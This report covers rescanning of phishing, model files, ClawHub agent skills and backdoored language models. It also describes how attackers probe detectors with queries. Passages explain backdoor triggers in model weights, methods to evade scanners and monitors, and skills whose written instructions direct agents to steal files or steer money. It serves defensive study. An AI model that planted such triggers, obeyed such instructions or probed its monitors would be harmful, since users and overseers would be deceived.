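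Virus Bulletin uses a more informative denominator for the added filters. It divides the number of malicious samples a filter catches by the total number that got past Microsoft, including those the filter missed. The tester therefore has to know independently which messages are malicious. This is possible with a prepared test stream but much harder with customers' live mail, where a message that every detector misses looks just like a harmless one.

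Two of Microsoft's competitors object to the benchmark. In *Prevention Before the Inbox*, Check Point complains that Microsoft counts only messages that an added filter moves after delivery. Check Point's product stops most harmful mail before delivery, so the better it works, the less it has left to move. Proofpoint argues that a large clean-up is partly a sign of how much harmful mail got through in the first place. Both companies want to sell filters, but their objections hold because they follow from what the benchmark counts.

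Proofpoint's evidence on speed is less convincing. Proofpoint gives the same median, 41.7 minutes, for two different quantities. One is the time Microsoft took to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, and the other is the time threats spent in Microsoft's inboxes before Proofpoint identified them. The testing company SE Labs reviewed the method of Microsoft's first benchmark in July 2025, but Microsoft didn't add the figures for the purge until its second benchmark.

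### How long phishing sites last

A late check is useful only if the attack is still going on. Over five months, Lee and colleagues followed 286,237 phishing addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body whose members share reports of phishing. A program visited each site every 30 minutes and stopped after three failures in a row. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of appearing in the feed. The mean was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks, the longest for 38 days. Imitations of the US Postal Service had a median life of under two hours, compared with almost nine hours for imitations of Facebook.

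Google Safe Browsing detected only 18.4% of the addresses, after an average of 4.5 days. Half of the detections came within 5.8 hours, but here too a few very slow ones raise the average. The detection rate was low partly because the sites were short-lived. The sites that Google never listed lasted a median of 2.7 hours, which left little time to find them.

Lee and colleagues also report that 83.9% of sites had gone offline before Google detected them, but they describe this figure in one place as the share of Google's detections that came after the site had gone, and in another as the share of takedowns that came before Google's *average* detection time. The second would be much weaker evidence, since most detections were far quicker than the average. Under either description, many blocklist entries came too late to protect anyone.

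Oest and colleagues measured when victims visited phishing pages, using records from a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many of the pages loaded images or other material from the company's real website, or sent victims there afterwards, so the company's records showed when people had visited a fake page. From October 2018 to September 2019, an average of 21 hours passed between an attack's first and last victim. Detection came about nine hours after the first victim's visit, and by then more than 60% of the victims had already visited.

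| | Oest and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 404,628 | 286,237 |
| Companies or brands imitated | 1 | 1,654 |
| Start of the clock | First victim's visit | Listing in the industry feed |
| End of the clock | Last victim's visit | Site stops responding |
| Result | 21 hours on average | 5.46 hours median, 54 hours mean |

The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Lee and colleagues criticise the earlier sample because it covers one brand and only pages that used that brand's own material, which most phishing pages don't. Within that brand, the method could observe about 39% of the known phishing hosts. But Lee and colleagues start timing only when a site appears in the feed. They assume that few victims visit before then and cite *Sunrise to Sunset* in support, although that study found that victims visited for nine hours before detection.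 The 5.46 hours are best read as the time a typical site has left once someone has reported it.

A site can also stay online after victims stop visiting it. In the earlier study, the last victim visited about 12 hours after detection on average, while the sites in the later study stayed online for 54 hours. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but a site's time online probably overstates how long it does harm.

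The blocklists reacted much faster in *PhishTime* than Google did in the later study, probably because the *PhishTime* researchers reported their test sites directly. Google doesn't belong to the Anti-Phishing Working Group and had to find the sites listed in the group's feed on its own. If that explains most of the difference, defenders would gain more time by sharing reports than by building a better classifier.

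### Short attacks and long-lived items

The check at delivery matters most when the attack is short. No later check can help the people who visited a phishing site before anyone had detected it, and in the one study that counted victims, they were the majority. *PhishTime* calculates from the victim data that waiting three hours instead of one can increase the number of victims by up to 20%. A nightly search of mailboxes would come too late for most victims, however good its detector was.

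Checks on opening are the next best protection against these attacks because they can use a detection as soon as it reaches the blocklist, whereas the purge has to find every copy of the message before the recipient clicks.

But averages over attacks understate the value of later checks. The largest 10% of the attacks that Oest and colleagues studied accounted for 89% of the victims, and some of these campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months. From about a day after detection, victims' visits again fell more slowly than the number of new phishing emails, which suggests that people were still following links in old messages. A mail provider usually can't take down the website, but it can remove those messages. For campaigns like these, it would need to search back much further than 48 hours.

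Detecting phishing after the victim clicks can still limit the damage. Fraudulent transactions that resulted from phishing came an average of 5.2 days after the victim visited the phishing site. A company that knows who visited the site often has time to secure their accounts.

Re-checking matters most for items that last a long time and that the host can remove. An attachment stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it, and the provider can scan it again whenever its engines improve. To re-check a link, the provider has to visit the page again, because the page can change while the message stays the same. About a tenth of the sites that Lee and colleagues followed changed in structure between discovery and takedown, so a verdict from the first day may describe an earlier version of the page. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, against 1.93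 hours for those that changed once. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that changing a site's appearance helps it survive. But they visited each site only once every half hour, so a site had to last at least 50 hours to have 100 recorded changes. These sites may therefore have more recorded changes because they lasted longer.

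## Scanning shared AI models and agent skills at upload and afterwards

People may download a popular AI model for years, and the site that hosts it keeps the file, so the site has far more time for a second check than a mail provider dealing with phishing. The largest such site is Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. ClawHub is a newer marketplace for agent skills, run by the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to do a new kind of task.

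### Why a model file can carry malicious code

A model's weights are numbers that a program has to save to a file and later load. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, does this by default with pickle, a format from the programming language Python. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the stored data. Those instructions can also import and run functions, so loading a model file can run an attacker's code before the user enters a prompt.

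CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two models on Hugging Face in which ReversingLabs found malicious code that connected to a fixed internet address. The researcher who analysed them thought they looked more like a trial of a new method than a real attack.

Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a format that holds the numbers without any instructions to run. For this danger, a safe format is better than a scanner because it doesn't need regular updates. But many people still use pickle, and some other model formats can carry code too.

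### What Hugging Face scans and what users see

Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit (a saved change to a repository, the folder that holds a model's files) triggers a scan. ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits when Hugging Face wrote its guide to them, so the site added a second scan that reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. The site shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious imports, though Hugging Face warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof". Cisco later announced an updated ClamAV engine with detection designed for AI files.

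Two outside companies scan the files as well, and they treat code inside a model differently. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags any code that could run as suspicious, whatever it seems to be for, because harmful code can look innocent. JFrog's scanner analyses the code for signs of harm, since, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, code inside model weights isn't always malicious. Guardian should therefore miss less harmful code but raise more false alarms.

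Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Many of those models may be harmless. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* gives a much smaller count of 25, which covers only hosted models that JFrog identified as malicious and that no other scanner on the site had flagged.

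Since October 2025 the site has also shown results from VirusTotal. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) describes VirusTotal as "continuously" scanning all of the site's more than 2.2 million public repositories, but the procedure it describes is a lookup. When somebody opens a page, Hugging Face compares the file's hash with VirusTotal's database and shows the stored result, if there is one. It doesn't send the file. A model that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal gets no result, and a stored result may be years old. The advantage of the lookup is that a new verdict reaches the next visitor without Hugging Face having to scan anything.

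Visitors see a badge beside each file and a warning if any file in the repository is unsafe. A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting, still running or has failed, so it doesn't show that the file passed. According to the malware page, users see a warning and decide for themselves what to do. A developer whose program downloads a model by name may never open the page where the warning appears.

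### Whether old model files get a second scan

Hugging Face's documentation does not state whether the site re-scans old files when a scanner gains new detection rules. An earlier version of *Malware Scanning* listed two triggers for a scan, a commit and a visit to the repository page. The current version lists only the commit. Hugging Face may have changed its practice or shortened the text.

Protect AI's account also leaves it unclear whether stored files are rescanned when detection improves. In the first six months of the partnership, the company added four detection modules and worked through more than 200 reports of weaknesses in model files. It applies the improvements automatically to "the model scans on Hugging Face", which could mean all stored files or only new ones. In one month it answered 226 million requests from the site, in about 8 milliseconds each. That is too fast to scan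 a model file of several gigabytes, so most visitors must have received stored results.

This matters because the other scanners had already let through the 25 models that JFrog found. Anyone who depends on an old pickle file should treat its badge as the result of a scan of unknown date and scan their own copy with a current tool.

### ClawHub's malicious skills and its agreement with VirusTotal

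ClawHub drew attackers almost as soon as it opened. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, summarises the reports from early February 2026. Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills, and Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. The Hacker News described skills that posed as useful tools while stealing data or opening hidden access to the computer. A skill runs with the agent's permissions, so it can reach any files and accounts the user has let the agent use.

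The same news report mentions an analysis of 3,984 skills, of which 283 (7.1%) had serious flaws that exposed passwords and keys. A careless author can introduce such a flaw, so a reviewer has to tell carelessness apart from theft.

That month OpenClaw announced an agreement with VirusTotal and published the steps of the new check:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into an archive in a fixed way, so that identical files always produce the same hash.
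2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal already has a language-model review of that package, ClawHub uses the stored verdict.
3. If not, ClawHub uploads the whole package. VirusTotal scans it, and its Code Insight tool, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do.
4. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
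5. ClawHub scans every active skill again each day.

The language-model review is needed because a harmful skill may contain no malware. A sentence in plain English can direct an agent to send private files to a stranger, and antivirus engines have no signature for that. OpenClaw acknowledged that even with the review, scanning was "not a silver bullet" and a carefully written malicious instruction could get through.

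Re-scanning a whole marketplace every day is unusually ambitious, but OpenClaw didn't explain whether each re-scan includes a new language-model review. If it repeats the steps above, the lookup in step 2 will find the existing review and return the same verdict. The antivirus results might still change, but the language-model review, which is the part designed for agent skills, would not run again.

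### Five skills that stayed available

Unit 42 studied the ClawHub marketplace from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, were screening it, and found five harmful skills that users could still download.

| What the skill offered | What it did | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Help with TradingView, a site for market charts (two skills) | Led to a program that steals data from Macs | One passed, one had no verdict |
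| Links to services such as Reddit and Spotify | Led to a known data-stealing program | Clean on VirusTotal |
| Advice on foreign banks and brokers | Steered users to links that earned the publisher money | Not blocked |
| A joint launch of a cryptocurrency token | Pooled the agents' money and let the operator buy first | Not blocked |

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, but they show that skills could get past the checks in several ways. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them, but deleting a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies people have already installed.

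The skill that offered links to other services is the clearest failure of re-scanning. JFrog had described it publicly in March, and it was still available in mid-May. If ClawHub ran its daily re-scans as announced, it scanned the skill about 60 times in between. These scans were not independent chances to catch the skill, because the harmful part lay outside what the scanners examined each time, and new signatures could not change that. If they had been independent, with a 10% chance of recognising the skill each time, all 60 would have missed it only about 0.2% of the time.

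An operator can deal with this kind of blind spot by recording "could not examine" as a separate result and holding the item until something can examine it. ClawHub now does this in at least one case. It rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files because one of its newer scanners can't inspect them, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*.

The financial adviser escaped detection for another reason. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommended some of them. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the package on ClawHub. As with the Adobe Reader PDF, a re-scan could find the instruction to fetch something but not what the server would send. Unit 42 advises monitoring a skill's outgoing connections and comparing them with its documentation.

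Neither the adviser nor the token scheme needed malware to make money for its publisher. Signature matching can't recognise the harm, because that requires working out whose interests the skill serves.

Missing the two TradingView skills is harder to excuse, because they used the same lure as more than 300 of the skills that researchers had exposed in February. The first scan should have caught them. One account published both on 17 May, so re-scans had little time to work. Nobody had turned the known pattern into a working rule, and scanning more often would not have changed that.

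### Scanners that rarely agree

In June 2026, ClawHub began combining three sources of evidence: VirusTotal, its own static analysis, and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. ClawScan, now a language-model agent, weighs all three and issues the final verdict. OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 that ClawScan called malicious |
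|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 (73%) |
| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | Not given |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 (7%) |

OpenClaw had expected the scanners to overlap, but 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. Requiring two flags removed mostly noise on VirusTotal, where the antivirus engines all look for malware. ClawHub's scanners look for different things, so the same rule would discard most of their findings, including real ones.

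Treating a single scanner's flag as enough to call a skill malicious doesn't work either. The published overlaps imply that about 35,600 skills, more than half of the total, had a flag from at least one scanner. SkillSpector flagged malicious skills far less often than ordinary ones. It measures how much damage a skill could do, and plenty of legitimate skills need broad permissions. ClawHub therefore shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't use them to block skills.

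VirusTotal does much better in the table partly because ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before classifying skills as malicious, which made the two more likely to agree. Nobody independently verified the classifications of all 67,453 skills. ClawScan also labelled 25,504 of them (38%) suspicious, and users will learn to ignore a warning that appears so often.

The pipeline has kept changing. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed VirusTotal as supporting evidence. The current version drops VirusTotal and lists SkillSpector, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawScan's risk analysis. It ties each audit to a release and doesn't mention daily re-scans. These may continue, but users can't count on them.

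OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* says publishers can request a re-scan if they think ClawHub has wrongly flagged their skill. But the publisher of a harmful skill that passed has no reason to request one, so correcting a false negative depends on ClawHub's own schedule or on a user's report.

Some of ClawHub's verdicts include the information needed to schedule re-scans well. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows a benign verdict for one skill, dated 11 February, and names the reviewing model as gpt-5-mini. By June, ClawHub was using GPT-5.5. An operator with such records can start by re-scanning the skills that only an older model has reviewed.

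### Behaviour learned in the weights

A model can also have a backdoor in its weights, which a reviewer can't read like code or instructions. To create one, someone trains the model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. For example, a coding model might write safe programs unless the request contains a certain phrase. The model file contains no malicious code, so it passes an ordinary malware scan, and behavioural tests miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

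Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), found that simple prompting can often recover whole examples, including the trigger. The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text and selects fragments that stand out. It then tests whether each fragment takes over the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

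Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. On a site with more than a million models, even a 1% false positive rate would mean over 10,000 false alarms.

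The scanner is weaker when the harmful output varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code. Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may also be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This tested only finding triggers by sampling, not Microsoft's full method, but it suggests that memorised text won't always reveal the trigger.

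Two studies from November 2026 examined the weights of a suspect model without running it on any text. Both compared a finetuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the original model and several clean finetunes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly the change in the weights acted on each token (a word or piece of a word) and looked for tokens that stood out compared with the clean finetunes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script summarised the change on one page, and a language model compared that page with a short description of what the finetuning was supposed to do.

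| Method | Size of models tested | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | About 360 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Bulut | 270 million | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

These results come from different backdoors and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Khilar's test was also stricter than a detection test, because it required the method's top candidate to be part of the actual trigger. Bulut tested by far the largest number of clean models, so the 2.2% false positive rate from that test is the most informative of the three. If 1% of uploaded models had such a backdoor, about 28% of the alerts would be correct.

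Bulut's reviewer could also take purpose into account, flagging only 1 of the 47 models when the hidden change was described as intended. But it found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, a common, low-compute kind of finetune that adds small matrices to a model. When it instead received a comparison of the two models' outputs, which requires running the suspect model, it found 41 of those 48 backdoors and 46 of the 47 full finetunes.

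Neither study shows that its method would work on the large models that many people use. Bulut's largest test used a model with 1 billion parameters and only 36 finetunes. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) at 7 billion. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding work on hidden triggers through its TrojAI programme in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that weight analysis works best on small models with clean ones for comparison and gets much worse on large, complex ones. They call large language models an unsolved security problem.

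Deliberate evasion makes backdoors harder to detect. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, and Bulut didn't test against such an attacker. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals what the backdoor is.

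A pass from today's weight scanners is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, especially if the model is large. But as scanners improve, a host can rescan its whole collection. To use methods like Khilar's and Bulut's, the host would have to record which original model each finetune came from and keep a copy of that model.

If a scan finds a backdoor, the host should withdraw the model rather than try to repair it. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues likewise found that existing repairs can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that it is gone. They recommend monitoring models for unusual behaviour while people use them, as well as checking where they came from.

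## What an adversary learns from one check and from many

An attacker who knows how Khilar's backdoor scanner works can defeat it. Attackers rarely have a description of the detector they face, but they can often learn about it through queries, which are submissions whose verdicts they get to see. How long a detector stays useful depends partly on how many queries an adversary can make before the real attempt and how much each verdict reveals.

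### Finding a boundary by halving

An accept-or-reject verdict gives an adversary at most one bit of information, and it gives that much only when the adversary considers both outcomes equally likely. An adversary who is 99% sure that a message will pass gains about 0.08 bits, on average, from trying it.

A single bit can still be very useful to an adversary if it concerns the exact item they plan to use. If the detector blocks that item, the adversary has to change it and try again, and with enough tries they can find the boundary between what the detector blocks and what it allows.

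Suppose a filter blocks one message and accepts another, and 1,024 small changes turn the first into the second. The adversary wants the earliest version that passes, because it is closest to the message they wanted to send. Trying the versions in order could take about a thousand queries. Starting with the version halfway along is much faster. If the filter blocks it, the earliest passing version is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this halves the remaining candidates each time, so ten queries are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). No method can guarantee success with nine, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases. Halving assumes that the verdict switches only once across the sequence and that the filter doesn't change during the search.

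If the operator delays each answer by a week, the ten queries take 70 days, because the adversary needs each answer to choose the next query. But an adversary who can submit several versions at once can divide the range into more parts each week.

| Versions submitted each week | Time to find the boundary | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 days | 10 |
| 3 | 35 days | 15 |
| 31 | 14 days | 62 |
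| 1,023 | 7 days | 1,023 |

To get the full 70 days, an operator needs both a delay, which limits the number of rounds, and a rate limit, which caps the number of queries in each round.

### Filters with thousands of features

Real filters look at thousands of features, such as which words a message contains, and an adversary could change any of them rather than move along a single line of 1,024 steps. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many queries it takes to get a persuasive message past such a filter. Their adversary starts with an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and one example of a message that it accepts. Every change to the ideal message makes it less persuasive, and the adversary wants the most persuasive version that passes.

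The adversary doesn't need to know how the filter treats every possible message. With 1,000 words that can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, far too many to try. Lowd and Meek asked whether the number of queries the adversary needs could grow polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

They proved that it can for linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities, the adversary can get as close as they like to the lowest possible cost. If the features are yes-or-no facts and every change costs the same, the adversary can find a message that costs at most twice the minimum. They can do this without working out whether a particular feature ever affects the verdict, which can be extremely hard.

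Lowd and Meek then trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. They simulated an adversary who started with one message of each kind and could change only the words on a particular list. The table shows the median number of queries.

| Words the adversary could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
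| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 words chosen at random | 23,000 | 9,000 |

At 1,000 test messages a day, 9,000 queries take nine days and 261,000 take more than eight months. The resulting messages were at most 50% worse for the adversary than the best possible ones. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never started, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. But Lowd and Meek chose methods that were easy to analyse, and they expected an adversary who knew something about spam to need far fewer queries.

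*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to any filter for which either the blocked items or the accepted items form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Such filters include linear filters and many anomaly detectors, which accept whatever falls within a region of normal behaviour. The paper also shows that the adversary can find an item that passes and is close to the one they wanted to send, without first reconstructing the filter's boundary.

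If the blocked region is convex, their simplest method runs a halving search in both directions along every feature. With D features and L halving steps, it takes at most 2DL queries, or 20,000 for 1,000 features and ten steps. They also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, here 1,000. Adding features therefore increases the number of queries needed, but only roughly in proportion. The queries within each halving step don't depend on one another, so an adversary who can send them all together still needs only ten rounds. With weekly answers and no rate limit, probing the filter with 1,000 features takes the same 70 days as probing the single line.

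The adversary's task is much harder in the other case, where the accepted region is convex, as it is for many anomaly detectors. With the method Nelson and colleagues describe, the number of queries for each halving step grows roughly as D⁵. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ queries, more than any mail service would process. The method is therefore impractical, even though the number is polynomial. A better method may exist, so the figure doesn't prove that such detectors are safe.

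Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter is fixed, that it always gives the same answer to the same item, and that the adversary knows its features and can submit any combination of them. They acknowledge that real adversaries face more obstacles. For example, a spammer has to write an actual email with the desired features. Both papers leave open what happens when the filter changes during the search.

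Many real attackers may not be this systematic. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a phishing-page detector in commercial use. The study found a small number of pages altered to fool the detector, and their makers had used blurring, cropping and misspelling, not published attack methods.

### Testing malware before release

The simplest way for an adversary to use queries is to keep revising until something passes. Van Liebergen and colleagues describe malware authors who do this with VirusTotal's engines, so a clean first scan may mean only that the file was revised until it passed. Suppose the engines have a 95% chance of catching each draft, independently of the others. An author then needs an average of 20 drafts to get one that passes, and releases that one. The engines catch 95% of drafts but, on the day of release, miss the file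 that reaches victims.

VirusTotal shares what it receives with antivirus companies, so criminals who want to test malware pay for "counter-antivirus" services that run the same kinds of engines privately. One such service, AVCheck, let malware authors test against several engines without alerting the companies that make them, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The Dutch police described it as one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world, according to INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*.

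Police shut down AVCheck on 27 May 2025. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four domains and a server. The sites also sold crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. SecurityWeek reported that investigators also obtained the service's database, where email addresses and other data linked AVCheck's use to known ransomware groups. Queries that the antivirus companies could not see had still left a record that could identify the people who made them.

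Closing one service makes private testing harder for a while, but antivirus makers can't prevent private testing because their engines run on customers' computers. Anyone with a copy of a detector can query it as often as they like without the maker seeing the queries. The same applies to AI detectors. Eykholt and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, left source code and passwords exposed on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the model and test against it in private. Rate limits and delays only work if the detector stays on its operator's machines.

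### Making the adversary commit first

At a one-time gate, the defender commits to a detector first, so the adversary can study it and adjust the item until it is ready to submit. Re-scanning reverses this order, because the adversary must release the item before some of the detectors that will check it have been built. The adversary cannot test the item against those future detectors, even through a testing service.

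In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in a case where people had a good reason to try to fool the detector. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes to photos before people post them online. A face recognition system that a company trains on these photos should learn misleading features and fail to recognise the same people in ordinary photos. Fawkes alone had more than 500,000 downloads. But once a company has copied a photo, it can train any later model on that copy, which the photo's owner can no longer change.

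The researchers used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities and altered all the training photos of one person at a time. With an older model, the system misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of test photos, compared with 8% for unprotected people. An updated version of Fawkes raised the error rate to 100% on the model it was designed to fool, but it failed against MagFace, a newer face recognition model, and against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not CLIP.

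Switching to a better tool didn't restore the protection. When half of a person's photos were altered with the original Fawkes and half with the update, the error rate on the model that the update was designed to fool fell from 100% to 6%. The model could learn the person's face from the older photos regardless of what the person posted later.

The dates weaken some of this evidence. MagFace came out eight months after the original Fawkes but a month before the update, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes also failed against older models that it hadn't targeted. These results therefore show that the tools failed against unfamiliar models, not specifically against future ones. A separate experiment tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers altered ordinary images to fool a group of image classifiers from around 2015. The alterations also fooled other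 classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

A company doesn't have to wait for better models to recognise people in altered photos. Because the tools were public, the researchers could run them on other people's photos and train a model to ignore the alterations. That model recognised people who used the tools as well as it recognised anyone else. Another model detected altered photos with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall. When an evasion tool is widely available, the defender can use it to make training examples.

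Face recognition especially favors the side that moves second, because faces change slowly and a photo stays useful for years. A later detector is much less of a threat to a phisher who collects passwords in a day than to someone who hides a backdoor in a widely shared model.

### What visible re-scans give away

Re-scanning may also help adversaries, because each result they can see gives them more information about the scanner. A VirusTotal report can reveal up to 70 bits, one for each engine, although the real amount is much smaller because related engines tend to agree. Someone who watches the results for their old file can learn which company detected it first and roughly how long a new variant is likely to go undetected. Hugging Face's public badges give similar clues, and a ClawHub publisher can also use a re-scan request as a query.

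Visible re-scans give an adversary information they can use on their *next* item. That information doesn't help with an item they have already released, since they can't alter the copies other people hold. It also adds little if they could get the same answer by submitting a new file to the updated detector. Visible re-scans therefore give away the most on a platform that otherwise limits queries carefully.

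Such a platform can re-scan privately and announce removals in batches without naming the detector or the feature that triggered it. But honest publishers need an explanation to fix a false positive, and users who have installed something dangerous need a prompt warning, which matters more than secrecy once the threat is confirmed.

### Rate limits, delays and coarse answers

An adversary who searches for a boundary leaves a pattern of queries that the operator can look for. Eykholt and colleagues ran two standard attacks on an image classifier. The attack with full access to the model needed an average of about 7 queries to cause a mistake, and the one with access only to its outputs needed about 63. Against a version of the classifier given extra training to resist such attacks, the averages rose to 21 and 72.

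Each query in these attacks was a small modification of the one before, so a monitor can detect the search from the similarity between queries, without recognising any single query as harmful. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that compared each new query with the previous 50. In 100 trials of each attack, it stopped 93 and 87 attempts against the hardened classifier, but only 59 and 76 against the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier was so easy to fool that many attacks succeeded before the monitor had enough queries to detect them. The two defences therefore work better together, because a harder target forces the adversary to send more queries and risk detection by the monitor.

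Because the monitor kept only a short history of queries, an adversary who spaced the suspicious ones far enough apart, with harmless ones in between, almost always succeeded. An adversary with several accounts could also divide the queries among them, so the monitor has to compare queries from all users. Limits and monitoring raise the adversary's costs and give the operator time to respond, but they can't stop someone with enough patience and money.

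Delaying answers is practical only for some kinds of checks. Lowd and Meek's adversary sends messages to its own test account and watches which ones arrive. Delivery reveals the filter's decision, so a mail provider can't delay that answer for a week without delaying everybody's mail. A marketplace can more easily make a new publisher wait a week, and an auditor can delay a report on an AI model even longer.

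Operators should also avoid giving more detail than they need to. A score on a scale with 1,024 levels can carry ten bits, as much as ten accept-or-reject answers. Eykholt and colleagues describe how Proofpoint's mail filter, discussed earlier, used to attach its model's scores to the headers of scanned emails. Outside researchers sent the service many emails, trained an imitation of the model on the scores, and used the imitation to design messages that got past the real model. Removing the scores would have made this harder but not impossible. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky imitated their own company's malware detector using only its yes-or-no verdicts.

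### Hidden and randomised detectors

The operator can also run a second detector that the adversary doesn't know about. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a survey of defences, argues that an attacker may plausibly know everything about the main classifier but is less likely to know everything about a separate detector beside it. The detector stays hidden only if the adversary can't see its effects, and if it blocks items, the adversary can learn from each block. The operator can reveal less by using it only to choose which items to investigate or re-scan, but some harmful items will remain available in the meantime. Secrecy also offers less protection if the item being checked is an AI model that can recognise a test.

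*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) proposes leaving some informative features out of the gate. A very strict gate accepts only items that closely resemble legitimate ones. It is hard to get past, but an adversary who succeeds has learned to make items that look legitimate in every respect the defender can measure. The defender can't find those items later or use them to train a better detector. If the gate ignores some features, more harmful items get in at first, but they still look unusual on those features because their makers never learned about them. An operator who re-scans can then use those features in the second detector. Weakening the gate would be a mistake for items that do their harm at once.

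Neither design should depend entirely on secrecy. Sethi and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the adversary knows how it works.

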